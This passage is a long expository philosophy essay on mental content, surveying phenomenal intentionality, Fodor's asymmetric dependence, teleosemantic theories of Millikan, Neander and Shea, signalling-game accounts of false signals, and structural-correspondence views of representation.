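
People hold most of their beliefs without consciously thinking about them. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green, though they have no conscious experience of believing it. On Searle's account, the belief is a disposition to have the conscious thought that grass is green. One objection is that a man may sincerely think that women are equal to men while treating them in plainly sexist ways. He seems to have sexist beliefs, but he is disposed to have conscious thoughts that contradict them.

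Uriah Kriegel proposes instead that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational interpreter would ascribe to it if she knew all the facts about the person's experiences and all the physical facts. This can handle the case of the sexist, because the interpreter takes his behaviour into account. But if those facts give her sufficient reason to choose one content, it is unclear why they can't fix the content without her. Angela Mendelovici and Galen Strawson deny that beliefs that aren't currently conscious are really about anything. Mendelovici allows that people have "derived" representations that play much of the role of beliefs, though she doesn't count them as genuine cases of aboutness.

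The unconscious stages of vision and the processing that works out a sentence's grammar raise the same problem. Defenders of the programme stress that this matters little for cognitive science. Everyone agrees that these states respond to features of the world and influence later processing, and that it is useful to treat them as if they had content. If scientists need nothing more, the remaining dispute about whether these states have "real" aboutness may be verbal by Chalmers's test. In that case, cognitive science cannot refute the programme, but the programme is also less useful for explaining how vision works.

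Reference to outside things needs more than experience. You, a counterpart of you on a distant twin of Earth, and a mind that an evil demon has deceived about everything could each have a thought that you would express with the name "Bill Clinton". Your thought would be about Clinton, your counterpart's about another man, and the deceived mind's about nobody. Horgan and Tienson say that all three thoughts share the presupposition that there is a person of a certain kind, and that each refers to whoever, if anyone, fits it in the thinker's own surroundings. On this view, experience fixes the content, and the content and environment together fix the referent. They warn that people use "about" for both the content's directedness and the reference, which makes it sound as if the deceived mind's thought both is and isn't about someone.

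Walter Ott objects that aboutness necessarily relates a mind to the world outside it, and that most versions of the programme don't explain how a feeling could do this. Horgan and Tienson can reply that they explain how a thought *purports* to refer, and that the environment determines whether it succeeds. But on their account, the deceived mind refers to nobody because it has not been in "the right sort of relations" to anyone. Specifying those relations is a large part of what causal theorists are trying to do. The programme may therefore remove the need for a causal theory of content, but it still needs something like a causal theory of reference.

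### Three arguments that reduction must fail

The regress of readers from the first part of the discussion can serve as an argument for irreducible aboutness:

1. Marks and sounds have only derived aboutness.
2. If the same were true of every thought, the borrowing would never end, and there would be nothing to borrow.
3. So some thoughts have original aboutness.

This is a fairly good argument, though Dennett would reject it. But it fails as an argument that aboutness is *basic*, as Hospers's comparison with the sun shows. The sun produces its own light, but physicists can explain why it shines in terms of hydrogen nuclei, which do not glow.

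The record of failed reductions gives a different kind of support:

1. Philosophers have repeatedly tried to say, in non-intentional terms, what it is for a thought to be about something.
2. Each attempt has either got clear cases wrong or used a term such as "believes" somewhere in the definition.
3. So there is probably no correct account of this kind.

A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* calls such an argument "something and not nothing", which seems about right. Its force depends on why the attempts failed. Many of the failures in Chisholm's examples have the same cause. What Jones does about his aunt depends on all his beliefs and desires together, so no single belief can be defined by its own characteristic behaviour. David Lewis later showed how to define a whole set of such terms at once, by their causal relations to one another and to perception and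 action. This removes the circularity that defeated definitions of one belief at a time. The philosopher Woodward objects that these relations do not give thoughts determinate content, and takes this as a sign that causal relations are the wrong kind of thing to produce aboutness. If so, the failures had a common explanation and more ingenuity won't help. But the failures alone don't establish Woodward's claim about causal relations, so it needs a separate argument.

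Being unable to paraphrase a statement in more basic terms also doesn't mean that the facts it describes are irreducible. Nobody can translate "This lamp costs twenty dollars" into a sentence about particles, yet few people think that prices are basic, or that the lamp's price could differ between two physically identical worlds.

The argument from determinacy is the most ambitious, because it is supposed to show that no physical account could succeed:

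1. A person can think about rabbits, as opposed to undetached parts of rabbits.
2. The physical facts about her brain, her behaviour and her surroundings fit both descriptions of her thought.
3. So something besides those facts makes her thought about rabbits.

Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so the cause of a person's thought seems to fit both descriptions equally well. Saul Kripke devised a similar case about arithmetic. "Quus" is an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 but otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers that large, her past answers don't show whether she meant "plus" or "quus". Members of the phenomenal intentionality programme say that experience determines which thought a person is having. Horgan and Tienson find it plainly false that this is indeterminate, since thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking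 of undetached rabbit parts.

Adam Pautz, who thinks that consciousness comes first, points out that anyone who accepts both premises has to give up physicalism. A physicalist will therefore reject one of them, and the easier one to doubt is that the physical facts leave the matter open. Nobody has surveyed all the physical facts about a person, and it would be surprising if we could tell by reflection alone that no combination of them favours the rabbit interpretation. Appealing to experience also doesn't obviously help with Kripke's case. The feeling of meaning "plus" would have to determine the right answers to endless sums that the person has never considered, and it is no clearer how a feeling could do this than how a brain state could.

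### Quine and Fodor on what to conclude

W. V. O. Quine rejected the other premise. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Either translation can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, provided the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match. Quine thought no further fact settled which translation was right, and that the same was true of ascriptions of belief.

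Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can explain the intentional vocabulary in other terms. He concluded that an independent science of aboutness would have nothing to study, though one could instead respond by setting up such a science. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalls that Quine admitted the "practical indispensability" of talk about beliefs but called it an "essentially dramatic idiom". When we report what someone believes, even a mouse, we imagine ourselves in their position and say what we would say there. These reports can be more or less faithful, but Quine saw no strict standard of faithfulness, so he gave them no place in an account of what the world is ultimately like. Using similar standards, he also excluded statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Scientists make such statements all the time, so one could reasonably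 suspect that the standards are too strict.

Jerry Fodor shared Quine's view that aboutness must fit with the rest of science, but he was sure that people really have beliefs. He therefore held that aboutness, if real, must be something else. In the passage from *Psychosemantics* (1987) that Segal quotes in *Keep Making Sense*, Fodor says that aboutness must be identical with, or perhaps only supervene on, properties that are neither intentional nor semantic. If it supervenes on them, there can be no difference in aboutness without some difference in those properties. This is a weaker requirement than the paraphrase that Chisholm looked for. Prices, for example, supervene on other facts.

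A primitivist can ask why a real property has to meet Fodor's condition. Charge doesn't reduce to mass and motion. When nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, they eventually accepted it as basic rather than concluding that it was unreal. Fodor needs a reason to think that aboutness isn't basic too.

### How would a basic relation move an arm?

The best reason to doubt that aboutness is basic is that it would then apparently have no effect on behavior. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) includes the causal role of content among the things a theory of aboutness has to explain. For example, a woman thinks there is beer in the fridge, and she walks to the kitchen. If she had thought the beer was in the garage, she would have gone there, so what her thought is about seems to affect where she goes. But her leg muscles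 contract because of signals from motor neurons, which fire because of other neurons. If these physical causes are enough to move her legs, and the aboutness of her thought is something additional to them, her legs would apparently have moved the same way without it.

A primitivist could deny that physical causes are enough to explain why neurons fire. Some neurons would then fire when physical causes alone would not have made them, and there is no evidence of that. Alternatively, aboutness might be real but have no effects. It would then have no effect on what people say about it, and Chisholm would have written the same book even if his thoughts had been about nothing. Electric charge avoids this problem because the laws of motion include it, so changing a particle's charge changes how the particle moves. Nobody has proposed a comparable law for aboutness. Such a law would be odd, since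 people think about Poseidon and next year's holiday, neither of which can exert a force on anyone now.

Searle can say that aboutness affects behaviour the way a hammer's hardness affects a nail. Hardness is a real feature of the hammer, but it doesn't compete with the forces between the atoms, because it results from how the atoms are arranged. This is a good answer, but it isn't available to a primitivist, who denies that aboutness results from anything more basic. Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality programme can at least avoid the difficulty about distant objects, because they locate content in the thinker's own experience. They still have to explain how experience affects behaviour, which is no easier if experience is basic.

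Fodor thought the best idea anyone had had about how thoughts could cause actions was that minds depend on brains. If the woman's belief about the beer is a physical state of her brain, the belief and her neurons aren't rival causes of what she does. But reducing the belief's *content* to physical facts may not be enough to show that the content affects her actions. You and your counterpart on Twin Earth could be in the same brain states and say "Clinton" with the same mouth movements, although your thoughts are about different men. If a reductionist says the difference lies in how each of you came to have the thought, then what the thought is about depends on facts that are not among the causes moving your mouth now.

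## Can aboutness be explained by information, causes and functions?

If aboutness reduces to simpler facts, we should be able to say which facts make a state about horses rather than something else. Information is an obvious candidate, since smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone has beliefs about either. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain the content of thoughts in terms of this kind of information. Many later theories are attempts to repair or replace his proposal.

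### A measure with no room for mistakes

Mutual information, the measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. For two variables X and Y it is:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of values. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty about how a fair coin will land. Exchanging X and Y leaves every term the same, so the measure has no direction.

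Suppose a researcher records 200 of an animal's encounters and finds that one of its internal states fires for all 90 horses and for all 10 cows met at night, but stays silent for the 100 other things. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that the animal mistakes some cows for horses in the dark. The state fires in half of all encounters, and 45% of encounters are with horses, so it carries about 0.76 bits of information about whether the animal has met a horse. Firing at horses contributes 0.45 × log₂ [0.45 / (0.5 × 0.45)] = 0.45 bits to this total, firing at cows contributes −0.12, and staying silent contributes 0.43. But the state carries more information, a full bit, about whether the animal has met something that is either a horse or a cow at night, because it fires for exactly those things.

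If a state represented whatever it shared the most information with, this one would represent "horse or cow at night", and none of its 100 firings would be a mistake. Any state's errors could be eliminated in the same way, by adding whatever wrongly triggers it to its content. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem. Mutual information also fails to distinguish a category from its complement. The state shares a full bit with "neither a horse nor a cow at night" too, since knowing whether a thing belongs to a category also means knowing whether it falls outside it.

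Dretske used a stricter relation, which he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state indicates C if the probability of C, given the state and suitable background conditions, is one. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only visitors ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells made of nuts, the bell no longer indicates a visitor. Indication isn't symmetric, because a visitor may fail to ring, but it still doesn't allow for error. In the example, the probability of a horse given that the state fires is 0.9, so the state indicates either a horse or a cow at night, rather than a horse.

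Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, gives Dretske's reasons for not lowering the required probability to 0.9. Dretske wanted information to be preserved along a chain, so that if smoke indicates a fire and the fire indicates that lightning has struck, the smoke also indicates the lightning. And if a signal carries two pieces of information, he wanted it to carry their conjunction. With a threshold of 0.9, the second principle fails because two claims that are each 90% likely may be only 80% likely to be true together. The first fails for similar reasons.

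Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only what causes a state under good conditions should count towards its content. In daylight, only horses trigger the state in the example. But one could equally say that the state means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night, so a theorist needs a reason to let the daytime cases settle what it means at night. Dretske appealed to learning for this reason. A teacher trains the animal until the state fires for the right things, and if anything else triggers it afterwards, that counts as a mistake. Fodor objected that a cow at night would also have triggered the state on the last evening of training. The animal has therefore learned to respond to horses and to cows at night, even if no such cow appeared. The teacher presumably intended it to learn "horse", but a reductionist can't appeal to the teacher's intentions.

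### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses. A cow in the dark triggers the state only because it looks like a horse and horses trigger the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states the theory as three conditions, which together are enough for a state to mean "horse":

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
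2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because horses do, and horses would still cause the state if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at the present time, and is not just a matter of how the links arose.

If horses no longer triggered the state, cows at night wouldn't trigger it either. If the animal learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would go on triggering it. The dependence runs one way, so the state means "horse". The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food once made it salivate. The bell's effect depends historically on the food's, but salivation doesn't mean food.

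Fodor's theory uses facts that the record of 200 encounters leaves out. Two animals could have identical records but differ in what would happen if one of the links broke. This improves on counting, but the conditions seem too hard to satisfy. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode can make almost any group of neurons fire, and would still do so if horses could not. Condition 2 then fails for nearly every state in the brain. Fodor's laws concern an "intact" perceiver, which might exclude the electrode, but it is hard to say what counts as intact without saying how a brain is supposed to work.

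A different problem is that horses trigger the state only through patterns on the retina. Suppose first that there is just one such pattern. If horses changed their appearance, they would stop triggering the state, but the pattern would still trigger it. The link from horses therefore depends on the link from the pattern and not vice versa, so the theory implies that the state means the pattern. If there are many patterns, breaking the link from any one of them leaves the other links in place. No single link then supports all the rest, so the theory gives the state no content.

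It is also unclear what would produce such a dependence. Resemblance alone doesn't explain why one link should depend on the other, because in the dark a cow looks as much like a horse as a horse looks like a cow. The natural explanation is that the perceiving animal mistakes the cow for a horse, but this assumes that its state already means "horse". *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor must show that the laws governing actual thinkers have this structure, not merely imagine cases that meet his conditions.

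### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective. On this account, a thing's function is what earlier things of the same kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. So a thing can, in a sense, be supposed to do something even though nobody designed it or wants anything from it. Teleosemantics uses such functions to explain how a state can be wrong.

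Dretske tried adding function to information in 1986, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested the idea against the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the world is also downwards, into mud without oxygen. Oxygen is poisonous to them, so an experimenter can kill them by leading them upwards with a bar magnet. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske saw that natural selection seems to support both descriptions, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

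Ruth Millikan's theory, which she first published in 1984, looks at how an organism uses a state as well as at what the state responds to. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives a compact version of it, which one can put as a procedure:

1. Find the producer, which makes the state, and the consumer, which responds to it. They may be two animals or two parts of one animal.
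2. Find the consumer's function, by asking what past consumers did that led natural selection to preserve them.
3. Ask what the state had to correspond to in the world for them to do this in the way they did. Millikan calls this a Normal condition, with a capital because it need not be the usual one.
4. That condition is the state's content. If the state occurs when the condition doesn't hold, it misrepresents.

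A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving saved beavers when danger really was nearby, so a splash means danger at that time and place. This would be true even if most splashes were false alarms, provided that the true ones saved enough beavers. Splashes also vary systematically with what they mean. A later splash means later danger, just as a honeybee's dance at a different angle means nectar in a different direction. Millikan's theory thus includes a structural correspondence, a mapping from relations among signals to relations among the things they represent, but the consumer's history determines which mapping counts.

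Suppose the animal in the horse example is a foal, and the state makes it follow whatever it has seen. The mechanism spread because foals that followed horses got back to their herd. Following cows didn't get them back, so the 10 firings at cows are errors. Now suppose the animal is a horsefly, which can feed on either. The mechanism then spread because it responded to both horses and cows, so the same 10 firings are correct. The two animals' states share exactly the same information with their surroundings, so information can't explain why the firings are errors only in the foal.

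When a foal mistakenly follows a cow, its eyes and brain may be working as well as they ever do at night. On Millikan's theory, an error requires only that a Normal condition is missing. A malfunction, such as an injury to the foal's eyes, is one way for that to happen.

### Fly, food or moving dot?

The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Philosophers have proposed at least three contents for the visual state that triggers the tongue, and which of the frog's snaps count as mistakes depends on which content is right. The damaged frog in the last column snaps at an experimenter's hand, as some frogs with thalamus injuries do.

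| Content of the state | Snaps at a rolling pellet | Snaps at an edible beetle | Damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something small, dark and moving" | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| "Frog food" | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| "A fly" | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Fodor argued that we can't use functions to choose between these. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things are equally good for the frog. The usual reply is correct that natural selection preserves a trait because of some of its effects and not others, even when they always occur together. For example, the heart was selected because it pumps blood, not because it thumps. But this doesn't settle the frog's case. Detecting a moving dot helped frogs catch things, which fed them and so kept them alive. All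 these steps contributed to the survival of frogs with this mechanism, so none is a side effect like the noise of the heart.

Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food. The state's consumer is the system that controls the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it could do this only when there was food where the frog snapped. Light on the retina did not feed frogs, so the theory seems to avoid the problem that the eye raised for Fodor. Critics object that frogs also needed the food to be free of disease and no crow to be nearby, and that nobody wants to include all these conditions in the content. Millikan replies that a state can have such specific content only if its producer is sensitive to something that carries information about those conditions. This seems reasonable, but it gives the producer a larger role in determining content than it had in her early statements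 of the theory.

Karen Neander explains what a visual state represents by looking at the system that produces it. On her account, the state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can preserve a sensitivity only if some animal has it, and a frog's eyes and brain have never been sensitive to nutritional value. They respond to a certain size, shade and motion, so this is what the state represents. The system also responds to the light entering the eye, but Neander excludes the light because responding to it was a means of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her choice of content fits mainstream theories of vision, in which the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties. Her account is limited to perception, however, because it relies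 on things causing the states that represent them, and tomorrow does not cause thoughts about tomorrow.

David Papineau starts with desire, whose content he takes to be the effect it has the function of producing. He takes a belief's content to be roughly the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. If a man goes to the fridge because he wants food and has a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed. A frog may not have separate beliefs and desires, and for a long time Papineau thought that its state had no determinate content. In 2016 he adopted a more general account that covers simple creatures, in which the content is whatever condition ensures that the frog's behaviour fulfils the function of the whole system. If that function is to get food, the result is close to Millikan's.

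Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. Neander can say that the state represents red, which explains the kimu's behaviour much better.

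Mendelovici objects that a theory of content shouldn't settle what the world is like. Some philosophers think that nothing is coloured. If they are right, our experiences of colour are all false in the same way, though very useful for finding ripe fruit. Teleosemantics seems to rule this out, because it implies that an experience that reliably helps animals by corresponding to some property of surfaces represents that property accurately. Defenders can accept this and say that colours are properties of surfaces. That may be true, but it would be odd to learn it from a theory of how thoughts get their content.

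Neander's reading of the frog explains which objects it snaps at and what happens when its thalamus is damaged. Millikan's explains why frogs have the mechanism and why snapping at pellets does them no good. Both accept all these facts, so by Chalmers's test much of their disagreement about the frog is verbal. Bergman (2021) argues that leaving the frog's content partly open is harmless, because this indeterminacy is more like ordinary vagueness than the radical kind Quine described, and because there are good reasons to think it does not spread to human beliefs. Without those reasons, nobody could be sure that a person who wants lunch wants food and not the uptake of nutrients.

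### Functions that an animal acquires by learning

Natural selection can't have preserved a state because it responded to cars or film stars. Fodor also doubted that it works on anything as fine as the firing of particular neurons, since mammals' brains vary so much and change with experience. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore let learning create functions too. (Demski's version appeals to optimisation in general.)

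Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops this idea. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly, vomits, and avoids such butterflies from then on. The vomiting is feedback that changes the bird's brain without any teacher intending it to. On Shea's account, the bird has a representation if three conditions are met. It must avoid the butterflies robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to this particular bird's survival must have stabilised the behaviour. And the behaviour must depend on internal states that have a usable relation to the world. This relation may be a correlation with poisonous butterflies, or a structural correspondence, as when the relations among states in a rat's brain match the distances between places.

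Shea doesn't divide the brain into producers and consumers, which is an advantage because many of its parts both send and receive signals. Some critics think his conditions are too easy to meet. For example, a plant that closes its flowers both when the temperature drops and when the light fades behaves robustly to a minimal degree, whereas one that responds only to temperature does not.

Learning also fails to solve the frog's problem. The bird now avoids a harmless butterfly with the same orange wings. This is a mistake if the bird's internal state means "poisonous", but not if it means "orange wings". The poison made the bird sick, but the bird learned to respond to the colour. Researchers who study trained neural networks face the same ambiguity when two features always occur together in the training data.

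### Signals that can be false

The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1969 how signals could acquire meaning by convention, and Brian Skyrms later removed Lewis's assumption that the parties are rational. A simple example has two monkeys and two equally likely states of the world, an eagle overhead or a leopard on the ground. One monkey, the sender, sees the state and gives call A or call B. The other, the receiver, hears only the call and either hides in a bush, which works against eagles, or climbs a tree, which works against leopards. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver does the right thing and 0 otherwise.

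At first the calls mean nothing. Suppose senders happen to give call A slightly more often for eagles. Receivers that hide when they hear A will do slightly better than those that climb, so hiding in response to A becomes more common, and this rewards senders that use A for eagles. Either natural selection or trial and error can continue this process until senders always give A for eagles and B for leopards. The reverse would have worked equally well. A population can also get stuck with senders that give the same call for everything and receivers that ignore it, which earns them 0.5 on average.

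Skyrms measures a signal's content by how it changes the probability of each state, using log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]. In the perfect arrangement, call A raises the probability of an eagle from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of a leopard to 0, so its content is the list ⟨1, −∞⟩. Averaging these numbers over all the calls and states gives the mutual information, but the list also shows which state each call makes more likely. Skyrms then takes the signal to mean that one of the states it hasn't ruled out is the case, so call A means that there is an eagle.

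As Birch shows, no signal can be false on this account, because a false signal would have to occur in a state that it rules out, and a signal rules out only states in which it never occurs. Suppose senders give call A for every eagle and also for a quarter of the leopards. The probability of an eagle given A is now 0.8, and the list becomes ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩. The call no longer rules anything out, so it means "eagle or leopard", which is always true in this game. Similarly, in the horse example, when the state fires, the probability of a horse doubles from 0.45 to 0.9 and that of a cow at night doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, so Skyrms's measure gives each of them exactly 1 bit.

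To fix this, Birch proposes that a signal means what it would mean if the system worked ideally. In a separating equilibrium, each state of the world has its own signal, and the population has no tendency to move away from this arrangement. A signal's content is the proposition that Skyrms's method would assign to it at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. For the careless monkeys, that is the equilibrium where senders give A only for eagles. To reach the one where they give A only for leopards, they would have to change their signal for every eagle and for most leopards. So A means "eagle", and it is false whenever a sender gives it for a leopard.

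This also covers deception, which is hard to describe as malfunction. In a model called the Philip Sidney game, one animal is either healthy or needy and can signal to a relative, which may then give it water. Signaling lowers the first animal's fitness, and giving water lowers the relative's. The water helps a needy animal more, but a healthy one also benefits, so it has a reason to signal as if it were needy. A healthy animal that does this is not malfunctioning, but its signal is false if the nearest separating equilibrium is one where only needy animals signal.

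Birch admits that sometimes no equilibrium is nearest, and that outside simple models it is hard to say which states are relevant. The second point matters more, because the disjunction problem then returns. If the relevant states are "horse" and "not a horse", the foal's state is close to an equilibrium in which it fires only for horses, and its responses to cows are errors. If they are "horse or cow at night" and "anything else", the foal's state already matches them perfectly, so those responses are correct. One could choose between these lists by asking which differences affect the foal's success, but then content would depend on usefulness, as in Millikan's theory.

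Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favours perceptions that track usefulness and not the real structure of the world. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs his argument with bananas, which are best when yellow and poor when green or black. A sender describes each banana's colour with one of four signals, and a receiver uses the signals to choose among three bananas. If the signals have to preserve the order from green to black, the best strategy scores an average of 0.48. A strategy that lumps green and black together as bad scores 0.67. But in Martínez's second model, which he bases on bark beetles, the best response depends on circumstances that the sender knows nothing about. The most useful signals then carry a lot of information about the colour itself, because the receiver has to combine it with information from elsewhere. Most animals combine several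 senses with memory, so their situation is more like the second model. This is also a reason to expect more determinate content in a monkey's representations than in those of a frog that snaps at whatever its eye picks out.

### Does teleosemantics assume what it sets out to explain?

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations unless they assume a system that already has them. By a representation Wu means a state that stands for something, whose content affects later processing, and which can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but sees a problem with the consumer, the downstream system that uses a state for guidance. Teleosemantics applies only to states that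 have a consumer, and Wu thinks that a consumer is already using them as representations, so appealing to one to explain the first representations would be like explaining the first replicating molecule by genetic replication.

Whether this is right depends on what "use" means. Imagine a single-celled swimmer with a molecule that changes shape in light. A mutation connects the molecule to the cell's tail, so the cell turns towards the light, where there happens to be more food. In the first such cell, the change of shape has an effect but no function. The cell's descendants multiply because they turn towards the light, and after enough generations the connection exists because it helped their ancestors. The change of shape now has a function, and it can mislead the cell if someone puts a lamp in a corner of the dish where there is no food. We can describe all of this in terms of molecules,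 movement and reproduction. The tail "uses" the change of shape only in the sense that it responds to it, so for very simple states the explanation is not circular.

Wu could reply that this describes only a physical state with a certain history, and doesn't explain why such a state represents anything. Wu makes a similar reply to those who explain representation by how mechanisms are organised. But defenders of teleosemantics claim that, in the simplest cases, representing just is having such a history and such effects. Similarly, if water is H₂O, no further process makes H₂O count as water. A critic can still deny the identity that teleosemantics proposes, but then has to name something that representations do and these states don't.

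Requiring that a failure count as one within the system's own organisation may supply this. Nothing in the swimmer registers that the lamp has misled it, whereas the vomiting bird's error changes what it does next, so the learning version of teleosemantics comes closer to what Wu wants. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a related objection that teleosemantics explains a poorer relation between minds and the world than real content. Mann and Pain, in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that this objection works only if a theory of content has to meet certain standards, such as explaining how states can be true or false, and teleosemantics fails to meet them.

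Wu makes a stronger point about how different a person is from a swimming cell. People can think about democracy and quarks, and someone can want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which no ancestor ever benefited from doing. Papineau answers that concepts get their content from their role in simpler thoughts and that people then recombine them. Nobody has worked this out in detail, which leaves a large gap in the explanation but doesn't make it circular.

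### What a successful reduction would show

*Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". If someone succeeded, aboutness wouldn't be a basic part of reality. Success would also count against the view that content is only a description people find useful, because the foal's state would have meant "horse" even if nobody had ever described it.

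A reductionist needs more than a list of physical conditions under which states have content. A primitivist can accept such a list and say that a law of nature connects those conditions to aboutness, which is something further. Fodor's three conditions are open to this reading, since he offers them only as sufficient conditions. To rule it out, the reductionist must argue that aboutness consists in the physical facts, and the best argument would be that those facts explain what aboutness does. Functions explain error well. They also help explain direction, since a state can have the function of corresponding to horses, while horses have no function of corresponding to the state. They have so far done less to explain thoughts about Santa Claus, who never caused or benefited anything. Most of the theories discussed here cover only which thing a state refers to, so they don't yet explain how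 Ava can think of Venus in two ways.

A reduction of aboutness can leave borderline cases, since a mechanism can acquire its function gradually. The failure of every theory so far would not show that aboutness is basic, for the same reasons that apply to Chisholm's failed paraphrases.

But standard teleosemantics, if it succeeded, would make aboutness depend on the past. Two physically identical states could have the same effects, yet one could represent a horse and the other nothing, because only the first had the right history. An exact duplicate of you that formed by accident would at first have no beliefs. Bence Nanay avoids this result by making a trait's function depend on what it would contribute to an organism's fitness rather than on what it contributed before, though critics have attacked this account of function heavily.

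## Does a map made by accident represent anything?

Suppose a drum of ink bursts and the ink runs over a large sheet of paper, where by accident it dries into a perfect street map of London. Nothing in London influenced the shape of the lines, and nobody has seen the sheet yet. According to classical teleosemantics, the lines represent nothing because they have no function. But they match London's streets, and a visitor who found the sheet could use it to get to Trafalgar Square.

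In 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a similar accident, in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* uses the ant to explain what Putnam called a causal constraint, under which a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection. The ant has no such connection with Churchill, and few people would say that it represented him.

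The ant didn't draw Churchill, because drawing someone is a deliberate act. But the line in the sand might still be a picture of him, since anyone who knew his face would see him in it. In the exchange with Byrnes, cubefox took the accidental map to show that ink on paper represents London only if somebody intends it to.

### Why a match might seem to be enough

Many theorists would start from the match instead. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, traces their approach to Frank Ramsey's remark, published in 1931, that beliefs are maps by which we steer. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe relies on each dot standing for a city, but she also measures the distance between two dots to learn how far apart the cities are, which nobody had to write down. If some brain states work in the same way, they seem to qualify as representations as much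 as the map does. Theorists also hope that this approach will exclude thermostats and other simple detectors, which many of them don't want to count as representations.

The usual name for the match is structural correspondence. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it for a relation V among vehicles v₁, v₂, … and a relation H among things in the world x₁, x₂, …. The two correspond if and only if there is a function f that takes the vehicles onto the things, so that for every i and j:

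V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

On a street map, the vehicles are the inked junctions, and f assigns each of them a real junction. V holds between two inked junctions when an ink line joins them, and H holds between two real junctions when a stretch of road joins them. The formula then requires a line between two inked junctions exactly when there is a road between the corresponding real ones. The function may assign the same thing to two vehicles, as when an index lists a renamed street twice. The things need not include everything in London, so a map can leave out the lamp posts.

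The sheet in the warehouse meets this definition perfectly. If structural correspondence is all it takes to represent something, the sheet represents London.

### Twelve maps made of coins

Unfortunately, almost anything else meets the definition too. Suppose a short street has four junctions in a line, A, B, C and D, and the only stretches of road between them run from A to B, B to C and C to D. Suppose also that a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter are lying anywhere. We can pair the nickel with A, the quarter with B, the penny with C and the dime with D. We can then define a relation, "linked", that holds only between the nickel and the quarter, the quarter and the penny, and the penny and the dime. Two coins are linked exactly when a stretch of road directly connects their junctions, so the coins correspond structurally to the street.

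There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the coins with the junctions. Each pairing gives a suitable relation, but a pairing and its reverse along the street give the same relation, so the coins match the street under twelve different relations. They match every other street with four junctions in a line just as well.

The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that science tells us only about the structure of the external world. Newman relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that one can find relations with any given structure among any collection of the right number of things. So if Russell meant only that *some* relations in the world have the structure that physicists describe, physicists could discover by observation only how many things there are. Likewise, if any relation counts, a heap of sand with enough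 grains matches London as well as the sheet does.

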